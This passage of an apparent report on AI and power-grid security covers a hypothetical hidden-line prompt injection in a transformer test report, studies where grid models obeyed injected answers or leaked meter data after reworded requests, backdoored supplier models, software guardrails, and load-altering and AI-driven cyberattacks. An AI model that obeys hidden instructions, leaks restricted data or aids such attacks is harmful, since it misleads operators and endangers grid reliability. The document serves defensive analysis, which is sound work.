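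A planner uses the summary to prepare a work order, which schedules the urgent inspection as a routine one next year. An independent engineering check could catch the error. For example, a simple program could flag any acetylene reading above a set limit, using the laboratory's numbers instead of the summary. A second language model would be a weaker check if it read the same file, because its input would include the same hidden line.

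The planner could also object, given enough time. Someone who approves 60 work orders in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. If reading an original test report takes 20 minutes, the planner could read at most 24 in a day, even doing nothing else. But if only six of the orders concern large transformers, reading their reports takes two hours, which a utility could reasonably require. An engineer who remembers that last year's gas levels were rising will also find a clean result suspicious.

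Network separation prevents the assistant from opening a breaker or changing a relay's settings, but it can't stop a bad decision, because staff carry the work order across the boundary themselves. If the neglected transformer fails, relays should disconnect it within a fraction of a second, and the grid normally has enough spare capacity to lose one. Customers might notice nothing, but the utility would lose a machine that is slow to replace and have less spare capacity for the next failure.

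This would be an unreliable way to cause a blackout, because the attacker would need a transformer to be faulty already and several safeguards to fail together. There appears to be no public record of such an attack on a utility.

### What tests on grid tasks have found

An early experiment shows how easily an unprotected model can be misled. Li, Yang and Sun (2024), in *Risks of Practicing Large Language Models in Smart Grid*, gave five models 423 short messages from public news sources and asked whether each described an incident at a renewable energy site. They then repeated the test after adding a sentence to each message telling the model what to answer.

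| Added instruction | Accuracy of the five models | Accuracy if a model always obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89–94% | – |
| Answer "no" | 52% | 52% |
| Answer "yes" | 48–59% | 48% |
| Reverse your answer | 34–43% | 6–11% |

The last column is calculated from their results. All five models answered "no" to every message when told to, which would have hidden every real incident. They were much worse at following the instruction to reverse their answers, so the low accuracy there reflects failures to follow the instruction as well as compliance with it.

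Li and colleagues also gave the models utilities' meter statistics and told them to reveal only summaries. Every model refused a plain request for the full data in all 100 attempts but disclosed it in all 100 when the researchers reworded the request. The safest response is never to give an assistant data its users aren't allowed to see.

The tested models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 3, are old by 2026 standards, and the researchers ran them without filters or other checks. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often the same sentences would work on a current product.

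Newer experiments tend to assume that an attacker may fool the model, and test whether ordinary software can contain the result. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built a control-room assistant for a simulated version of the Greek transmission grid. The model can only propose which analysis tool to run and with what inputs. A separate layer of software then enforces four rules:

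- Only tools on an approved list may run.
- No request may take more than a set number of steps, normally five.
- Any action with side effects, such as changing the system's state or sending a notification, needs an operator's approval.
- Every number in an answer must come from the simulation or database, never from the model's own text.

The researchers ran 118 tasks five times each, including 14 with hostile inputs. The assistant completed 93.7% of the 590 runs, and the rules held in all of them. Under attack, the model proposed using an unapproved tool 15 times, and the software blocked it every time. The rules also held in 1,416 runs with four different models. When they removed the software layer, the same model carried out all 45 actions that should have needed approval, and only 39% of its answers contained properly supported numbers. The checks took 12 to 16 milliseconds per request.

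This is good evidence that permissions belong in software outside the model, but much weaker evidence about human oversight, because a test program stood in for the operator and approved the proposals. In three runs, the model proposed an action on one power line when the task called for two. These runs still complied with the approval rule, so a real operator would have had to notice the missing line.

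Mylonas and colleagues also replaced the language model with a simple program that matched requests to tools using a fixed vocabulary. The program obeyed every rule and completed 77% of the ordinary analysis tasks, while the language model completed 92.5%. It failed all the tasks that needed several steps. A utility whose staff mostly ask routine questions might reasonably prefer the simpler program because it has no instructions for an attacker to override.

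*SiLR* (2026) reports a similar test of a grid agent whose proposed actions had to pass a screen before they took effect. None of 60 attacks succeeded. With so few attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 6%, which might be enough for an attacker who can try hundreds of times. The share of rejected proposals rose sharply during prompt injection, which suggests that the attacks did affect the agent and that the screen kept them from succeeding.

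### When the check relies on the same false data

A program that screens an agent's proposals can fail if it uses the same information as the agent. Suppose falsified readings show that a line can carry another 30 MW when it is already full. The agent proposes sending 20 MW more along it. The screening program recalculates the flows with the same readings, finds 10 MW to spare and approves the proposal. Its approval doesn't show that the proposal is safe, because both systems relied on the same false readings.

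*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) argues that earlier work on grid agents tested attacks on an agent's instructions or inputs, but not corruption of the evidence that both the agent and its safety check rely on. The remedy is to give the check its own evidence, such as readings from a separately protected sensor on the line. A human supervisor who sees only the agent's screen also needs separate evidence.

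The same paper describes an experiment in a simulated nuclear control room, where attackers used a series of messages to make teams of language models lose critical safety functions. Mylonas and colleagues note that added guardrails helped some of the models more than others. A utility therefore can't assume that a safeguard that worked with one model will work with its replacement.

### Depending on suppliers

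Few utilities could train a large language model themselves, so they rent or download one and usually buy the surrounding software from another company. Li and colleagues point out that earlier research on grid AI generally assumed that trusted engineers had trained the model on reliable data. A utility that gets its model from outside can't check either assumption. An insider or intruder at the developer could have trained the model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears.

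Weaknesses also come from the parts around the model, such as the document store it searches, its connectors to other systems and its updates. This risk is older than AI. In 2020, Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network management software, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. NERC later said that about a quarter of the utilities sharing security data with it had installed the compromised update, though the attackers exploited only a small fraction of all victims.

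Latitude Media reports that CAISO's Genie runs entirely in the data centres of its supplier, OATI, which already held CAISO's data. This avoids sending the data to another company, but a break-in at OATI could expose both the data and the tool. If several grid operators use the same supplier, one bad update could give them all wrong information at once.

AI tools need user accounts, and an attacker who steals an agent's password can reach everything the agent can. Utility Dive reports on a survey by Netwrix, a security company that sells products for managing such accounts. The survey covered organizations in general, and three-quarters of them weren't fully overseeing what their AI accounts did. Companies that used AI widely were more likely to have had a data breach in the past year (43% against 11%). AI may not be the cause, because these companies may also have more systems to attack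 and be better at noticing break-ins.

A utility can reduce its dependence on a supplier by giving each agent its own account with few permissions, testing updates before they go live, and keeping a way to do the job without that supplier.

### Keeping the skills to disagree

An assistant's errors are harder to catch when it is nearly always right. If it advises an operator ten times per shift and is right 99% of the time, the operator will get bad advice about once every ten shifts, after a long run of good advice that gave no reason to check.

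People who rely on AI can also lose the ability to check its work. There is little direct evidence of this from control rooms, but a study in medicine suggests the risk. After four Polish clinics began using AI to find growths in the bowel, doctors' detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28% to 22%. The study wasn't a randomized trial, so other changes may have contributed.

For a grid operator, the loss would matter most during a cyberattack, when staff may have to disconnect the assistant and everything else on the office network. Crews in Ukraine restored power within hours because they could still work manually. Utilities can preserve that ability by scheduling shifts without the assistant and asking operators to record their own judgement before seeing the assistant's advice. Both measures use up some of the time the assistant was supposed to save.

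### Could anyone work out what happened?

If the transformer in the example failed six months later, investigators would want to know why nobody had inspected it. They would need the exact file the assistant read (including the invisible text), the model version, the assistant's summary, and a record of who approved the work order. The expert Wilden quoted said most utilities couldn't assemble these records. That is one person's judgement, but Netwrix's figures on unsupervised accounts make it plausible.

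Most of the problem is solvable. Mylonas and colleagues checked their rules against a stored log of every action, and the log was complete in all 590 runs. Explaining why a model wrote what it did is harder, because it may answer differently when asked again and the supplier may have withdrawn the old version. Even a perfect log would show only that the model received the hidden line and produced a false summary, although in this case that would probably be enough to find the attacker's route.

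### New York asks for a list

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electricity, gas and water utilities to describe every use of AI in their operations within 60 days, by 16 November. They must also disclose their policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) uses "audit" in its headline and "inquiry" in its text. "Inquiry" is more accurate, because under the order utilities report on themselves and no inspectors are sent to test their systems.

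The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) says utilities will have to report twice a year and describes the requirement as one of the first of its kind in the country. The commission defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by people. That definition covers a decades-old demand-forecasting system as well as an agent, so a long inventory won't necessarily mean that a utility is risky.

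An inventory would show regulators that the maintenance assistant exists, which they may not otherwise know. To judge its risk, they would also need to know whose documents it reads, what it can change, and whether anyone checks its summaries against the originals. Twice-yearly reports could also miss a supplier's update that changes the assistant's behaviour between reports.

### The case for using it anyway

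Refusing these tools has drawbacks too. The planner who can read only 24 of 60 reports will miss some errors that an assistant reading all 60 might catch. Much of the clearest evidence of financial benefit comes from prediction and optimization, which don't necessarily involve language models. Larson (2026) reports in *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments* that NextEra, a large American power company, saved $20 million by using AI to improve dispatch, the choice of which plants run and when.

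Supporters also expect AI to make equipment last longer and speed up the response to outages. They complain in E&E News' *AI could make power grid more efficient — if utilities can persuade regulators* that regulators have rejected such tools for years. Kim Getgen, whose organization connects technology suppliers with potential users, says that "the system bias exists". Getgen has an interest in more adoption, but regulators do face lopsided incentives. Customers will blame them for approving an expensive tool that fails, but nobody can identify the outages that a rejected tool would have prevented.

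AI agents show promise at detecting attacks but are far from ready to replace an analyst. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on device logs from a simulated power grid. A person had to approve the agent's analysis plan before it started. One type of attack hides a disruption by replaying recorded measurements. The agent found one of five such attacks without examples and four of five with them, though examples helped less with other types of attack.

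In the same study, a language model that read the logs in a single pass caught 13 of 18 attacks and raised 16 false alarms in 180 normal periods. More than half its alarms were false, even though attacks were far more common in the test than on a real grid. At that rate, a utility that checked one period every hour would get about two false alarms a day. An analyst could handle them, and might welcome help with logs that nobody has time to read.

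AI can speed up parts of patching, such as matching new security warnings to a utility's equipment list and drafting a test plan. But the utility often still has to wait for the next maintenance shutdown, which is the slowest part.

Saman Zonouz leads Georgia Tech's DerGuard project and a laboratory that studies both the benefits and the dangers of AI. Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026) describes a laboratory project that combines AI with knowledge of power systems to detect attacks in near real time. Another project looked for weaknesses in solar inverters, the devices that connect panels to the grid. The laboratory has also shown in several studies that false data can trick AI systems, but the university gives no detection rates or other results for any of this work.

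Zonouz calls AI "both a shield and a target" and argues that "the right frame is resilience", meaning the grid should keep operating safely when an AI system fails or someone takes it over. For the maintenance assistant, that would mean putting less effort into finding a model that no hidden sentence can fool, and more into the acetylene alarm, the relays and the spare transformer.

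## Can connected devices and data centres be turned against the grid?

A load-altering attack targets customers' equipment instead of the utility's. The attacker switches many air conditioners, car chargers or computers on or off at once, and the grid has to absorb the change. There is no public record of anyone disturbing a grid this way, and researchers disagree about how hard it would be. In one simulation, about 210,000 air conditioners were enough to black out most of Poland, but in another, 24 million weren't enough to black out a large American grid. Some of the best real-world evidence comes from accidents in Virginia, where data centres have dropped off the grid without warning three times since 2024.

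### Why a sudden change matters

Operators can handle large changes in demand that are gradual or expected. After a sudden jump, the frequency falls at a rate of:

df/dt = f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

As before, f₀ is the normal frequency and H measures the energy stored in the generators' rotors. ΔP is the imbalance in gigawatts, and S is the capacity of the generators then running. Suppose a 60 Hz grid with an H of 4 seconds suddenly loses 3 GW of supply, or gains 3 GW of demand:

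- On a 300 GW system, the frequency falls at 60 × 3 / (2 × 4 × 300) = 0.075 Hz per second.
- On a 30 GW system, it falls at 0.75 Hz per second.

At these rates, the larger grid would take about nine seconds to reach 59.3 Hz, and the smaller one less than a second. Reserves need a few seconds to respond, so they could probably stop the fall on the larger grid but not on the smaller one. Other automatic protections then take over. Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, used these settings, based on the rules in Texas:

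| Frequency | Automatic response |
|---|---|
| 59.4 Hz | Generators disconnect after 9 minutes |
| 59.3 Hz | Relays cut off 5% of demand |
| 58.9 Hz | Relays cut off 15% in total |
| 58.3 Hz | Relays cut off 25% in total |
| 58.0 Hz | Generators disconnect after 2 seconds |
| 57.5 Hz | Generators disconnect immediately |

Generators disconnect because running too slowly can damage them, but each disconnection worsens the power shortage. Cutting off some customers first, but not hospitals, can prevent a chain of disconnections.

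Britain needed this protection on 9 August 2019. After a lightning strike, the grid lost about 1,900 MW of generation, nearly twice the reserve it was carrying, and the frequency fell from the usual 50 Hz to 48.8 Hz. Relays cut off about 1.1 million customers, who had power again within an hour. An attack that created an equal imbalance would have caused a serious outage but not a national blackout.

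### Could hacked appliances cause a blackout?

Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018), in *BlackIoT*, studied botnets, networks of hijacked devices under one attacker's control. An air conditioner uses about 1 kW and an electric water heater about 5 kW. Assuming each smart thermostat controlled two air conditioners, they estimated that those in North America controlled 35 GW in 2018. An attacker could use such devices against the grid without knowing anything about how it was running.

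In their simulation of a small test grid, a 30% jump in demand made every generator disconnect. Switching on 90,000 air conditioners was enough to cause that jump, which means the whole grid supplied only about 300 MW. The western North American grid, which the model represents in simplified form, supplies hundreds of times as much. They also simulated Poland's grid at its 2008 summer peak. A 1% jump in demand overloaded some lines, and the failures spread until 263 lines were out and 86% of demand was not being met.

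Huang and colleagues argued that these simulations left out much of what protects a real grid. They repeated the test on the small grid with a 15% jump in demand. All the generators disconnected when there was no load shedding, but with load shedding the grid lost 15% of its demand and then recovered, with every generator still running.

Huang and colleagues objected to how the 2018 simulation of the Polish grid handled power lines, which dropped out as soon as they exceeded their rated capacity. A real line heats up and sags, and its relay waits longer when the overload is small. Operators must also carry enough reserves to cover the loss of their largest plant. In Texas, that requirement was then 2,700 MW, nearly four times a 1% jump in demand at the state's peak of about 70 GW. Huang and colleagues therefore suspected that the modelled Polish grid didn't meet the normal security standard.

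They then simulated a real North American grid with over 5,000 buses and about 82 GW of demand:

| Sudden change in demand | Air conditioners needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% increase | 0.8 million | Frequency falls to 59.875 Hz; nobody loses power |
| 10% increase | 8 million | Relays cut off 5% of demand |
| 30% increase | 24 million | Relays cut off up to 25%; regions drift apart in frequency |
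| 30% decrease | 24 million | A quarter of generation disconnects; frequency settles near 60 Hz |

This is convincing evidence that a 1% jump wouldn't black out a well-run grid. The larger attacks would still do harm, since 5% of this grid's demand is about 4 GW, enough for more than a million homes. The simulation also makes the favourable assumptions that all the protection works and that the relays ignore any overload below twice a line's limit. In a test where demand rose by 10% and then fell by 20%, the frequency settled at 61.7 Hz. No generator disconnected immediately, but the same settings disconnect generators after 30 seconds above 61.6 Hz, so operators would have had very little time to lower the frequency.

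Another assumption was that the hijacked devices were spread evenly across the grid. *MaDIoT 2.0* (Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah, 2022) describes an attacker who strikes when and where the grid is least stable. This weakens the reassuring conclusion of 2019, but the attacker needs to know the state of the grid, which the 2018 attacker didn't. *Protecting the Grid Against MAD Attacks*, from the team that wrote *BlackIoT*, proposes a defence: running generators at levels that leave the lines enough spare capacity for a sudden change in demand.

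None of these simulations shows how many appliances an attacker could take over. Mirai, a botnet that knocked major websites offline in 2016, had about 600,000 devices, many of them cameras and routers. The botnet would have controlled 600 MW of demand if all its devices had been air conditioners, less than 1% of demand on the grid that Huang and colleagues studied, or 3 GW if they had all been water heaters, enough to cause serious trouble on a small grid.

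### When Virginia's data centres left the grid

A large data centre can use as much power as hundreds of thousands of air conditioners. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning protection device failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia. Automatic switches at both ends repeatedly tried to restore the line, which caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, each shorter than a tenth of a second. About 1,500 MW of data-centre load then moved to backup power.

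The data centres' own equipment disconnected them. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* traces most of the loss to a common protection setting that switches a site to backup power after three voltage dips within a minute and keeps it there until someone reconnects it manually. About 1,260 MW of load disconnected at the third dip and didn't return for hours. The frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz. The voltage also rose because less power was flowing through the lines, so operators had to switch off equipment that supports it.

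A larger event followed on 22 July 2026, when a wire pulled loose from another 230-kilovolt line. Data centres using 2,970 MW moved to backup power, which pushed up the voltage. About a minute later, the high voltage made sites using another 1,099 MW leave the grid too. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) puts the total at about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of these preliminary figures. The event was the largest of its kind that PJM, the operator of the biggest US regional grid, had experienced. The frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz, operators restored the balance within nine minutes, and the data centres returned to grid power within half an hour.

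The size of the February 2025 event, which came between these two, is less certain. PJM puts it at about 1,500 MW, while NERC's chief engineer put it at 1,800 MW, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*.

The 2026 event shows that a large grid can withstand a sudden change as big as one caused by hacking millions of air conditioners. PJM lost 3.8% of its demand without significant effects on reliability. But PJM belongs to an interconnected system of several hundred gigawatts. On a 30 GW grid with an inertia constant (H) of 4 seconds, the same loss in gigawatts would raise the frequency by 0.95 Hz per second. Load shedding can't help when there is too much generation, so power plants would have to reduce output or disconnect within seconds.

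In the Virginia events, one faulty line affected separate companies at the same time because they had chosen similar protective settings. An attacker who got into software or equipment that many sites share might be able to cause a similar loss deliberately, although nobody has demonstrated this publicly.

Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the data centres were "too sensitive" and disconnected too early. The remedy is a "ride-through" rule requiring large customers to stay connected during brief disturbances. NERC sent the first data-centre standards to FERC in November, but they were not expected to include such a requirement, and PJM does not expect one until 2027.

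### Could someone rent a data centre to attack the grid?

AI training makes a data centre's demand rise and fall regularly, because many chips calculate at the same time and then wait together while they exchange data. Data-centre load can also oscillate without an attacker. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) lists a case in 2022–2023 in which load on Dominion's network in Virginia swung almost 15 times a second.

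In July, the headline of TechRadar's *Experts warn hackers could shut down entire power grids* said they could do so "by hijacking cloud accounts". In the research it was reporting, the attacker is an ordinary paying customer. *Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, 2026) showed that software could make the power use of a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip used for AI, swing up to 6,000 times a second. The study then simulated 1,000 GPUs with their power use swinging in perfect unison on a 1 MW local network that got 90% of its power from DERs.

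The simulated network became unstable, meaning oscillations grew instead of dying away. Harmonic distortion, which compares current at unwanted frequencies with current at the normal frequency, reached 46.8%, against a recommended limit of 13%. TechRadar wrongly reported this as a loss of almost half the current. The two kinds of current combine as √(1 + 0.468²) = 1.10, so the total current rises by 10%. Heating in the wires rises by about 22%, which is still enough to strain equipment.

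The simulation also seems to exaggerate the attack. In the paper's formula, the GPUs' combined power swings between 250 kW and −150 kW, but GPUs can't feed power back into the grid. The claim about national blackouts comes from a separate simulation of Europe's transmission network, in which a disturbance affecting 2% of demand led to a loss of 81%. If total demand were 300 GW, 2% would equal the consumption of 24 million GPUs at 250 watts each. TechRadar's article itself calls the attack "purely theoretical".

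Ji and colleagues also tested six GPUs on a small network with real equipment. The servers' power supplies absorbed much of the fastest swings, but the backup power unit turned some of them into slower distortion that reached the network. Alexakis, Zhou and colleagues argue in *Rented Oscillations* (2026) that such fast swings would hardly travel beyond the local network. They instead studied swings of at most a few cycles per second, which pass through a data centre's electronics more easily.

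With permission, the researchers made part of a supercomputer's load rise and fall once a second. In a laboratory a kilometre away, the voltage moved by 0.2 volts, about a thousandth of ordinary mains voltage. This is the only test described here that involved a working public grid. It shows that such swings can be measured outside the building, but not that they can do damage. The researchers controlled only a small part of the machine, which also had batteries and flywheels to smooth its demand.

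They then simulated a 420 MW data centre. When many unrelated training jobs shared most of the load, its power demand swung by only 12% of the average. When an attacker controlled all the training, demand swung by 58%, or about 240 MW. One generator responded about nine times more strongly than a simpler calculation predicted, because the controls that normally dampen oscillations had reached their limits. They had reduced that generator's inertia by 30% to make the effect clearer. The grid kept oscillating but didn't collapse, although in practice a generator might disconnect to avoid damage.

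An attacker would need to control a large share of a data centre, and rental companies limit how much each customer can use. Attackers could get around those limits with false identities, so checking who customers are would help protect the grid. Operators can also compare each job's power use with that of the whole building. In one simulated case, this comparison identified all 3,455 computers responsible for a swing, out of 5,040. Alexakis and colleagues also propose delaying some jobs slightly so that their peaks fall in other jobs' pauses. This slows the work a little but also prevents unintended swings. Large batteries can absorb the swings too, but they cost more.

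### Do small generators and batteries weaken the grid?

Distributed energy resources give attackers more ways into the grid. A city with 100,000 rooftop solar systems has 100,000 devices that its utility doesn't own, and many of their owners never change the password. But each device controls very little power, so the total number of devices matters less than how many a single computer controls. Suppose a million home batteries can each supply 5 kW. If one manufacturer's cloud service controls them all, a single break-in could add or remove 5 GW, more than the 3 GW that continental Europe keeps ready for sudden losses. If ten unconnected companies control equal shares, a break-in at one affects 500 MW. This concentration of control is also one reason people are suspicious of Chinese-made inverters.

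Settings shared by many devices can disrupt the grid even without an attacker. German solar systems once had to switch off when the grid frequency reached 50.2 Hz. By about 2011 there were so many that a minor disturbance could have removed several gigawatts of generation at once, and Germany had to change the settings on roughly 300,000 systems. In Britain's 2019 power cut, about a quarter of the lost generation came from small generators whose own protection had switched them off.

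Solar panels and batteries also have no heavy rotors. When they replace conventional plants, H falls, and halving H doubles the rate at which the frequency changes. Batteries can make up for much of this by responding in a fraction of a second, unless the attacker controls them.

Recent studies suggest that attacks through home devices would be difficult. *Graph-based Impact Analysis of Cyber-Attacks on Behind-the-Meter Infrastructure* (2025) simulated an attacker who took over all of one manufacturer's home energy devices. The load on local transformers changed, but the network stayed within safe limits. However, the test networks were unusually robust, and a local study can't show how an attack would affect the frequency of a national grid. *Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure* (2026) examined an attacker who delays commands to devices in homes. Delaying one command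 had no significant effect. A serious attack would require intercepting many commands and waiting until the grid was already under strain.

Supporters of DERs also argue that they make recovery easier. A neighbourhood with solar panels, batteries and the right switches can keep a clinic running while the main grid is down, and home batteries are quicker to replace than large transformers, which can take a year. Manufacturers can often fix newer devices remotely, whereas a twenty-year-old controller may have no update available. But if an attacker destroys the software that receives those updates, technicians have to visit every site. They had to visit more than 30 wind and solar farms after the Polish attack, and an attack on home batteries could require visits to a million houses.

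Designers can remove much of the danger by making devices respond at different times. Great Britain requires new home car chargers to wait a random time, normally up to ten minutes, before they start or stop in response to a signal. If a false command reached 5 GW of such chargers, demand would change by about 8 MW per second instead of all at once, and reserves could follow that slower change. The delay has to work even when an attacker controls the company's servers, so the charger itself must enforce it and reject any unauthorized update that would remove it.

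## How much does AI help attackers, and how large a blackout could follow?

The best AI models can now break into a well-protected simulated company network without human help, typically for a few hundred dollars or less. One model has completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts. These results suggest that more attackers will be able to break into utilities' networks, but a break-in is only an early step towards a blackout. A week-long blackout for 100 million people would be about 10,000 times larger than the biggest well-documented one caused by a cyberattack. To cause it, attackers would have to succeed at dozens or hundreds of sites.

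Uplift is how much more attackers can achieve with AI than without it. To measure it directly, researchers would need two similar groups of attackers, one with AI and one without, to try to break into the same utility. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, point out that such studies are expensive, and impossible for some kinds of attacker. Most of the evidence therefore comes from testing what models can do alone, and from experts' estimates of what that would mean in a real attack.

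### Tests on simulated networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, tests models on cyber ranges. These are simulated networks in which a model must plan an attack, carry out many steps and recover when one fails. The table shows how often models completed the whole attack in 2026. Mythos is an Anthropic model, and the others are OpenAI's.

| Range | What it simulates | Model | Completed attacks |
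|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Same | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | GPT-5.5 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Same | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Well-protected company network | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
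| Zero Energy | Same | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | Same | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones has 32 steps and about 20 computers, and The Decoder reports that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. AISI announced in April that Mythos was the first model to finish it. The designers had left a weak route for models to find.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has no such route. A security company helped to build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not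 seen on its ranges before. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least about 78% under these conditions, since a model with a lower rate would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time.

Despite its name, Zero Energy contains no power equipment. It simulates the office network of an invented research company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several other conditions that matter:

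- AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking.
- The network had automatic defences, but no staff watching for intruders.
- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, though no passwords.
- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users.

Some of these conditions made the task easier, but the small network also had fewer ways in. AISI regards the result as a minimum because the models might do more with better tools or more time.

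Cooling Tower is more relevant to the grid, but there is less evidence from it. When the first version of Mythos failed there, AISI noted that it had got stuck on the ordinary IT sections, so the failure was weak evidence of its skill with industrial equipment. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the later version succeeded three times in ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5, tested earlier, completed The Last Ones but not Cooling Tower. There appear to be no published results for the Astra models on Cooling Tower.

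### What changes when someone is watching

In August 2026, CISA described two simultaneous exercises in which its own team used the same methods to attack two critical infrastructure organizations, one of them a water company. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that staff at one organization took infected computers off the network within 2 to 20 minutes. At the other, thousands of false alarms hid the real ones and nobody responded. CISA's team read the security staff's email to check whether anyone had noticed the attack.

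A model that needs 15 hours to get through a network would give alert staff plenty of time to interrupt it, if it set off an alarm. But CISA's team gained control of the main Windows accounts system and reached the most sensitive systems at both organizations, including the one that responded quickly. Alert staff make an attack harder and slower, but the lack of defenders in AISI's test isn't enough reason to dismiss its result.

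Tests on real products also give a more mixed picture than Zero Energy. The security company Irregular gives models real software and hardware and asks them to find unknown flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels aren't a reliable guide to difficulty for AI. Still, the improvement between models is large in all three lower categories.

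### How quickly this is changing, and who can use it

AISI also measures the length of the tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, based on how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The revision raises the implied growth from almost threefold a year to almost sixfold. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

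Most attackers can't use these models as AISI did, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public with safeguards and reserves a less restricted version for approved security users. OpenAI classes a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if the model can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. AISI thinks the Zero Energy results support OpenAI's decision to put both Astra models in this category.

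Safeguards offer less protection once anyone can download a similar model, because users can remove the safeguards from their copy. The Decoder reports that downloadable models now lag four to five months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. If that lag held, anyone could download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by about April 2027. But the lag may not hold, and AISI warned that its comparison doesn't show whether downloadable models will match the latest jumps in capability. Governments may have such models sooner. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that most assessments expect China to have comparable models in slightly less than a year, if it doesn't already.

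### Can AI plan an attack on industrial equipment?

Frenos, which sells security products for industrial systems, tested ten models in a study published in October. The researchers gave each model information about possible targets and asked it to work out the steps to reach a particular objective. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reports nearly 17,000 tests, including 2,520 attempts to write a complete attack plan. Three models succeeded in about 90% of attempts.

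The other published figures are hard to reconcile with this one. Three models that the researchers considered frontier models succeeded in only 18% to 32% of attempts. The best foreign downloadable model reached 36%, and the best American one reached 5%. If Frenos divided the attempts evenly, each model made about 252, so chance can't explain a gap between 32% and 90%. Perhaps some of the most advanced models refused to help, or perhaps the percentages count different things. Frenos did not name the models, so nobody else can repeat the test or compare the results with AISI's.

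Frenos benefits when utilities worry about such attacks, so independent tests are desirable, but that interest doesn't justify dismissing this one. The company's researchers used a fairly simple setup, and co-founder Harry Thomas thinks better tools would have raised the scores.

The more serious limit is that the models only had to write a plan. The researchers supplied information about the target that real attackers would first have to collect. Volt Typhoon spent more than 300 days inside one small Massachusetts utility collecting such information. The plan also has to work on equipment that may differ from its documentation. In Kyiv in 2016, attackers cut the power, but errors in their code prevented the more damaging part of the attack.

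### What stands between a break-in and a blackout

Suppose a model has taken over a utility's office network, as the Astra models did in the simulation. To cause a long blackout, the attacker still has to:

1. cross into the OT network;
2. work out which breakers would cut off customers, since the grid can lose most single lines without anyone noticing;
3. send commands that the equipment accepts, without alerting the operators too early;
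4. keep the power off after crews arrive to close the breakers by hand.

AI could help with all but the last. Much of that help would be engineering knowledge, which most hackers lack. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes that knowledge as the main barrier. It also reports a warning from the security company Kaspersky that engineers are teaching public AI models about industrial problems by asking the models for help. An expert in TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* worries that AI can already learn from freely available technical drawings and process manuals, so any determined activist could understand how a plant's controls work.

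There is some evidence of such help. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown intruder used Claude and GPT models to attack several Mexican government organizations. According to Process Online's *Adversaries leveraging public AI tools to target OT systems* (2026), the industrial security company Dragos found that the intruder had used AI to identify and target a water utility's OT environment. This case and the AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers that US agencies reported in August show that attackers are using AI to reach industrial equipment, but not that AI lets them sustain a citywide blackout.

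### Turning estimates into a risk

SaferAI, a French non-profit organization, tried to turn such capabilities into an estimate of harm. Murray and colleagues published its risk model in December 2025. For each type of attack, it multiplies four numbers:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

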